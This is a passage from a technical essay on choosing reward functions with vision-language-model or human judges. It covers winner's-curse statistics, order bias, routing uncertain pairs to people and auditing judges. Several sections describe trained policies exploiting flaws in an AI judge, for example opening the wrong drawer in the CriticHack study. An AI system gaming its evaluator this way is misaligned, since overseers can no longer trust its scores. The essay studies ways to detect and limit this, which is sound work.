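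Ties are the easiest case to handle. A new label can separate two tied candidates only if the candidates rank the two recordings differently, and the program can search for such pairs without a judge. B and C, for example, treat following too closely differently, so a judge only needs to see pairs where that difference changes the ranking. If no pair of existing recordings separates the candidates, as with C and D, the program has to produce new behaviour by training on both.

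This training can be short. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copies a partly trained policy, trains each copy briefly on a different reward function, and compares the results using a numerical metric. A person or a VLM could make the comparison instead. The method requires some training and is meant for small sets of candidates, so it would suit the last few left after scoring on stored comparisons.

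In their experiments, the ranking of the reward functions was unstable while the policy was still weak and became informative only later. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward that gave plenty of guidance, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the real goal. Starting with the high-guidance reward and switching to the other after a short warm-up gave a peak success score of 0.39, against 0.22 for using the later winner throughout, though results varied a lot between runs. Labels from the start of training may therefore favour reward functions that are useful only at the start.

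Fresh comparisons are also needed when a trained policy does something unlike anything in the store. A program could detect some of these cases by checking whether the new policy reaches positions or speeds that no stored recording contains. CoRe partly avoids the problem by sampling clips from the current policy, but on the rigid-object tasks its 500 labels run out within roughly the first quarter of training, so behaviour that appears later gets no labels.

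Someone should still watch the final policy, since it may have learned to exploit a loophole that no recording shows. If stored comparisons have reduced a thousand candidates to three, finding the best one takes three training runs and two new comparisons.

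## How far an AI judge can be trusted as candidates multiply

A vision-language model can supply the new comparisons that stored ones can't replace, and it costs less than a person. But a lower price per comparison doesn't change how many comparisons a search needs. Suppose an AI comparison costs a tenth as much as a human one, roughly the ratio Lee and colleagues estimated for summaries. The same money then pays for about ten times as many candidates if the search only has to find the best one, but only about three times as many (√10) if it compares every pair.

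*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this growth by having a VLM describe each robot video once, then comparing the descriptions as text. The number of video viewings then grows only in proportion to the number of recordings, even if the program compares every pair. However, unlike the VLM in the Gran Turismo search by Ma and colleagues, this one never sees two videos together, so it may miss small differences between them.

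Accuracy is the bigger problem. With more candidates to compare, the judge has more chances to make a mistake, and the search selects the candidates that the judge mistakenly overrates.

### Random errors

Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge gives each candidate a score equal to its true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This judge would rank two random candidates correctly 75% of the time. The program picks the candidate with the highest score, which probably has both good quality and an error that raised its score. Since quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of the winning score on average.

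| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement | True quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Adding candidates still improves the winner's true quality, but this judge needs 100 candidates to find a winner as good as a perfect judge would find among 16.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula. The winner's score overstates its true quality on average by

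√(V × (1 − λ)) × m

where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. In the example, V is 1 and λ is one half. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a similar formula for AI systems that repeatedly keep the best of several changes to themselves. It identifies the effect as the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

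The overstatement makes the scores a poor measure of progress. Going from 5 candidates to 100 raises the winning score by 1.90, but only half of that increase is real improvement. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, found that the bias nearly disappears when one set of data is used to select the winner and another to measure its quality. In a reward search, this would mean recording new videos of the winner and having those judged.

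Asking for several judgements of every candidate also helps, but only if the errors differ between judgements. With four independent judgements per candidate, the candidate judged best of 100 would have an average true quality of 2.24, compared with 1.77 with one judgement. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the average would be only 1.81. Arbuzov calculates that at this correlation, 12 judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Repeated calls to one model are likely to share many errors, and Arbuzov notes that errors are also correlated between different models.

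### A flaw that the judge always rewards

A wider search can make the result worse if some candidates exploit a flaw in the judge, such as a camera angle that hides a bad grip. Suppose 1% of candidates do this and the judge always ranks them first. The chance that a search of n candidates includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 5% for 5 candidates, 15% for 16 and 63% for 100.

If the flawed candidates are of average quality and the judge is otherwise the same as in the first example, the winner's true quality averages 0.78 with 5 candidates and 1.06 with 16, but only 0.65 with 100. This search works best with between 20 and 25 candidates. Asking the judge again would not help, because it would give the same answer.

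Using several small rounds doesn't avoid the problem. Five rounds of 16 candidates each will include at least one flawed candidate 55% of the time, even if every round starts from scratch. In practice, the language model revises the winner of each round, so once a flawed candidate has won, later candidates may inherit whatever made it win.

Human judges face both problems. In the ICPL trial, a volunteer picked the slower of two humanoids. If a car crashes just after a clip ends, everyone who watches the clip will miss the crash. Ten people probably have more varied blind spots than ten calls to the same model, but the calculations apply to any judge.

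In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a flaw of this kind in a real AI judge. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames whether a robot has succeeded. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained on the simulator's own measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

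This was training on the judge's scores directly, which puts more pressure on a judge than choosing between finished candidates does. The mechanism is similar, though. In the idealised form of this training, the new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means that training follows the scores more closely. For example, suppose that 15% of attempts succeed, 15% open the wrong drawer, and the other 70% achieve little. The judge scores the first two kinds 0.6 and the third 0.1. With β = 0.5, successes and wrong-drawer failures both rise to about 27%. The judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It only has to score it well above the ordinary failures that it replaces.

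On the usual test, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. It scored a random success higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Wrong-drawer attempts were only about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the average. For the other failures, the rate must have been about 91%.

The error also appeared on a physical robot, where training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts. A second judge, RoboReward-8B, had the same flaw. In a cube-stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted before training which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

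They also found a fix, which was to render each recording again with every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. With these images, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. The method needs a simulator or a model of the scene, and someone has to know what kind of mistake to remove.

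In other cases, the judge errs so often that training fails. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot trained to assemble a nut using a VLM's verdicts. The VLM often signalled success too early, so the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

### ROOT: descriptions instead of choices

In ROOT, a system by Sadikoglu and colleagues, a VLM describes each candidate's faults. ROOT stores every attempt in a tree that links each reward function to the earlier one it revises. Each entry contains the code, the trained policy, simulator measurements and a written description of the policy's behaviour. After the first few attempts, each new one has four steps.

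1. One language model reads the tree and proposes an earlier attempt to revise. A second has to find a weakness in the proposal and an attempt that the first overlooked. A third settles the matter and writes instructions.
2. Another call to a language model turns the instructions into a reward function.
3. The program trains a new policy from scratch.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches the policy from several angles and describes how it differs from the requested behaviour.

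The VLM watches each policy once and describes it, so its work grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. At the end, another model reads all the descriptions and picks the policy that seems to fit the request best. If a description conflicts with the measured speed or survival time, the other models are instructed to go by the measurements.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on three gaits: a sideways crab crawl and a spider creep for a simulated four-legged "ant", and a canter for a robot dog. The table shows measured accuracy, which depends mostly on whether the feet touch the ground in the right pattern.

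| | Crab crawl | Spider creep | Canter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.7% | 35.5% | 70.5% |
| Without the record of earlier attempts | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Without the record or the video descriptions | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The record made the larger difference, but it also contains the descriptions of all the earlier videos. The experiment had no condition with the record but without the descriptions, so it can't separate their effects. The figures also come from repeated runs of one selected policy per task, and a second search might have turned out differently.

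On the same three gaits, people preferred ROOT's policies in 51% to 63% of comparisons. A panel of three other VLMs gave ROOT's policies an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 2.91 for those of the five other methods. Scores and preference shares aren't directly comparable, but a gap of more than a point suggests a clearer win than the human preferences do. One possible reason is that the panel uses similar criteria to the Gemini model that guided the search. Google developed both that model and one of the panel's models, Gemma 4 31B.

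The panel's ratings were least informative for two other robot dog gaits, the trot (diagonally opposite legs move together) and the pace (legs on the same side move together). The table includes Eureka, Language2Reward and LAPP, which are three of the other methods.

| | Trot: AI rating | Trot: measured | Pace: AI rating | Pace: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 4.50 | 78.4% |
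| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 4.56 | 74.9% |
| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% | 4.39 | 13.7% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% | 4.17 | 7.5% |

On the trot task, ROOT and Language2Reward differ by 77 percentage points in measured accuracy but by only 0.06 points in the AI rating. A search that chose between them by this rating would be close to guessing.

However, the measurement is strict because it multiplies four scores, for survival, speed, coordination and smoothness. A robot that scores 0.6 on each gets only 13%. The panel rated only posture and coordination, so a high rating and a low measurement could both be correct for a robot that trotted well at the wrong speed. Sadikoglu and colleagues do not report the four scores separately, but they conclude that AI ratings alone can't establish that the legs move correctly.

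The measurements can also be misleading. For the crab crawl, Text2Reward's policy had a measured accuracy of 65%, against 48% for ROOT's, but the panel rated it much lower, 2.72 against 4.44. People preferred ROOT's crab crawl to the other methods' overall, so the panel was probably closer to human judgement here than the measurement was.

### Tests on videos of robots and games

The Gran Turismo judge agreed with people 74% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 79% of the time. Several tests from 2026 compare newer or different AI judges with human judges on videos of robots and games.

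In the largest robot test, Wang and colleagues had three people compare 200 pairs of videos of robot arms and took the majority choice. Eight fairly small open models judged the same pairs. *OSCAR* (2026) asked GPT-5 whether a real robot had completed its task in 100 clips, half of them successes. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) compared AI judges with human majorities on 80 pairs and allowed ties. *PlaySuite* (2026) had six people and several AI judges rate progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale, and counted how often two ratings were at most one level apart.

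| Videos | Task for the judge | Agreement between AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms, standard simulated benchmark | Pick the better of two | 78–87% |
| Robot arms, simulation matched to a real robot | Pick the better of two | 88.5–93% |
| Real robots | Success or failure | 78% |
| Paired robot rollouts | Pick the better of two, or a tie | 66–73%, or 73–78% with revised instructions |
| Gameplay | Rate progress within one level | 77–92% (people with each other: 93%) |

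Wang and colleagues report an average of 91.9% for the simulation matched to a real robot, but the eight rates in their table average 90.9%. *SWE-Game* (2026) instead measured rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. Its AI scores for the visual quality of 200 game clips had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings.

These rates are encouraging, but they depend heavily on which videos people chose for the test. Wang and colleagues' matched simulation included policies that succeeded in about 65% of attempts and others that succeeded in about 2%, so many pairs should have been easy to rank. Towards the end of a good search, the remaining candidates may all be similar. In the first worked example, the judge ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but only 60% of pairs that are 0.36 standard deviations apart, which is the average gap between the best two of 100 candidates.

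Accuracy also depends on the model. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on judging which of two images was closer to completing a task, using six control and robot tasks and four tasks in the game Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that CoRe uses, was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task. Some smaller models scored exactly 50% on several tasks, no better than guessing. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, was right only 7% of the time on opening a drawer. Because it usually chose the wrong image, adding more of its votes would have made the wrong result more certain.

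People aren't always a reliable standard either. *RoboWorM* (2026) had two people label AI-generated robot videos for realistic physics and for consistency between camera views. They agreed on physics in 53.6% of cases and on consistency in 56.0%. If people disagree this often, low agreement between a person and an AI judge is weak evidence of which one is wrong.

### Asking in both orders

The easiest error to detect is a preference for whichever video comes first. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, had an AI judge compare edits made by people with edits made by an AI system. The judge chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. The judge gave the same answer 83% to 87% of the time when the test was repeated in the same order, so repetition alone would have made it look fairly consistent.

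Stronger models have less of this problem. *PlaylistEval* (2026) had AI judges compare answers about very long videos, then swapped the labels A and B. A judge that chooses based on content should change its letter after the swap. Qwen 3.8 Max kept the same letter in 15% of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 22%, but the weakest model kept it in 49%, about what a coin flip would give. In Wang and colleagues' robot test, the judge chose the same video after the swap in 91.5% of cases, and its bias towards the first video was strongest when the two were nearly tied. Near-ties are common among the top candidates, so a wider search is more susceptible to this bias.

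Randomizing the order of the videos averages out the bias over many comparisons, and Wang and colleagues rely on this. It helps less in a search that compares each pair only once. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead ask GPT-4o mini about every pair in both orders and discard the pair if the answers contradict each other. The model compared robot movements written out as coordinates, and its accuracy was measured against the simulator's own reward rather than human judgments.

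| | Press button | Open door | Unlock door | Pull handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the check | 63.1% | 60.1% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy with the check | 72.3% | 65.2% | 71.7% | 67.7% |
| Pairs discarded | 36.7% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.4% |

The check works by removing guesses. When the two answers contradict each other, one is right and the other wrong, so a single answer would have been right half the time. For the button task, this predicts an accuracy without the check of

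0.633 × 72.3% + 0.367 × 50% ≈ 64%

which is close to the 63.1% in the table. The remaining answers are no better than before, and 28% of them are still wrong in both orders.

The check doubles the number of questions, and because some pairs are discarded, each remaining answer takes about 3.2 calls to the model. Discarding pairs is fine for training a reward model because the program can draw others, and Tu and colleagues found that keeping them as ties made training less efficient. In a search over finished candidates, however, a pair may be the only direct comparison between two finalists, so it makes more sense to count a contradiction as a tie or ask a person.

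Swapping the order in which candidates are shown doesn't correct errors that don't depend on order. Robometer scored attempts one at a time, so there was no order to swap, and it still gave high scores to attempts on the wrong drawer.

### Sending uncertain pairs to people

Another safeguard is to use a judge that costs little to run for the easy pairs and a more reliable one for the rest. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a reward model. The first judge is a small model that measures how well each image matches the task description. The more reliable judge, which the paper calls the oracle, can be a person or a large vision-language model.

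The program compares each of the AI judge's labels with the reward model's current prediction. If they roughly agree, it keeps the label. If they disagree very strongly, it treats the label as wrong and reverses it. It treats the pairs in between as uncertain and sends up to 32 from each batch of 128 to the oracle. The oracle's answers train both the reward model and two small layers added to the AI judge, so the judge improves over time.

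On eight robot-arm tasks, this method needed 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers than PEBBLE for similar success. Starting with a fast judge that had already learned a related task increased the reduction to between 75% and 90%. In one case, 2,500 answers worked as well as 25,000. Giving the oracle uncertain pairs worked better than giving it random ones. The fast judge took under 0.009 seconds per label, compared with about five seconds for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the large VLM in one set of experiments.

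Some of the budgets ran to tens of thousands of oracle answers per training run, far more than people could reasonably give, so the reduction in labelling is extrapolated from oracles to human labellers. In a reward search, the simplest method would send people the pairs on which a VLM gives contradictory answers. If that is 37% of pairs, as for GPT-4o mini, a knockout among 1,000 candidates would need about 370 human comparisons. This is fewer than if people judged every match, but the number would still grow in proportion to the number of candidates. Fixing the number of human comparisons would stop this growth, but people would then see a shrinking share of the uncertain pairs.

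This method also misses confident mistakes. If a judge always ranks a certain kind of bad candidate first, it isn't uncertain, so no person sees the pair. It is therefore worth having people check the winner of each round too, even when the judge is confident. In Gran Turismo, one person commented on each winner, which partly provided this check. Without those comments, only 3 of 10 searches produced an agent that drove cleanly enough.

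### Checking the judge against held-out human comparisons

Measuring how good an AI judge is requires human answers that weren't used to build it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the items for human labelling at random and tuning the judge's instructions only on other items. If someone adjusts the instructions until the judge does well on a set of pairs, its score on those pairs no longer shows how well it will do on new ones.

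The set also has to be large enough, and people often don't work out its size beforehand. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises studies that use convenience samples and rarely justify their size.

The Gran Turismo rates show how large it may have to be. Suppose that the true rates are 74% for the AI judge and 79% for people, and that separate random sets of pairs measure each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each set needs about

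(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.05² ≈ 1,120 pairs

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If we treat the human rate of 79% as exactly known, about 545 pairs are enough to tell that the judge falls short of it. We also need fewer pairs if the AI judge and a second person answer the same ones and we compare both with a first person. If exactly one of the two matches the first person on 15% of pairs, about 470 pairs are enough, though each needs two people.

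A rate of 74% measured on 250 human judgements, about as many as in the Gran Turismo study, has a margin of error of more than five points either way. OSCAR's 78% comes from 100 clips, so its margin is about eight points. None of the robot tests in the table is large enough to distinguish 74% from 79%.

A rougher check is often enough. Showing that a judge with a true rate of 74% is better than 65% takes about 210 pairs. The number of pairs doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so the audit doesn't have to grow with the search. But the more precise audit needs 1,120 human judgements, which is 80% of the number REvolve's entire search used. It is only worthwhile if the project uses the judge for several searches, or for one much larger than REvolve's.

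Human answers can also correct the judge's results. Suppose an AI judge prefers a new policy to an old one in 70% of 1,000 pairs of recordings. People check a random 100 of these pairs. On those, the judge prefers the new policy 68% of the time and people prefer it 58% of the time. The judge's figure is ten points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 pairs is 60%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, can give a more precise estimate than the human answers alone if the judge's answers correlate reasonably well with them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using the AI answers if their squared correlation with the human ones is below 0.2. The correction needs human answers for the particular policies being compared, so it suits a few finalists better than a hundred candidates.

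Random pairs are a poor way to find a rare flaw. If 1% of candidates exploit the flaw, about 2% of random pairs (22 of 1,120) include one of them. Even if the judge got all 22 wrong, its agreement rate would fall by only about 1.5 points, too little to notice. Robometer's high average similarly hid its problem with wrong drawers.

Watching the winners is much more efficient, because the search has picked out the candidates that the judge overrates. In the example with 100 candidates, the flaw has a 1% chance of appearing in a randomly chosen candidate and a 63% chance of appearing in the winner. Watching the winner takes one viewing per round however many candidates there are, but the viewer still has to recognise that something is wrong. Once a viewer spots a fault, the project can add pairs with the same fault to its test set and check any new version of the judge on them separately, so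 that the average doesn't hide the result.
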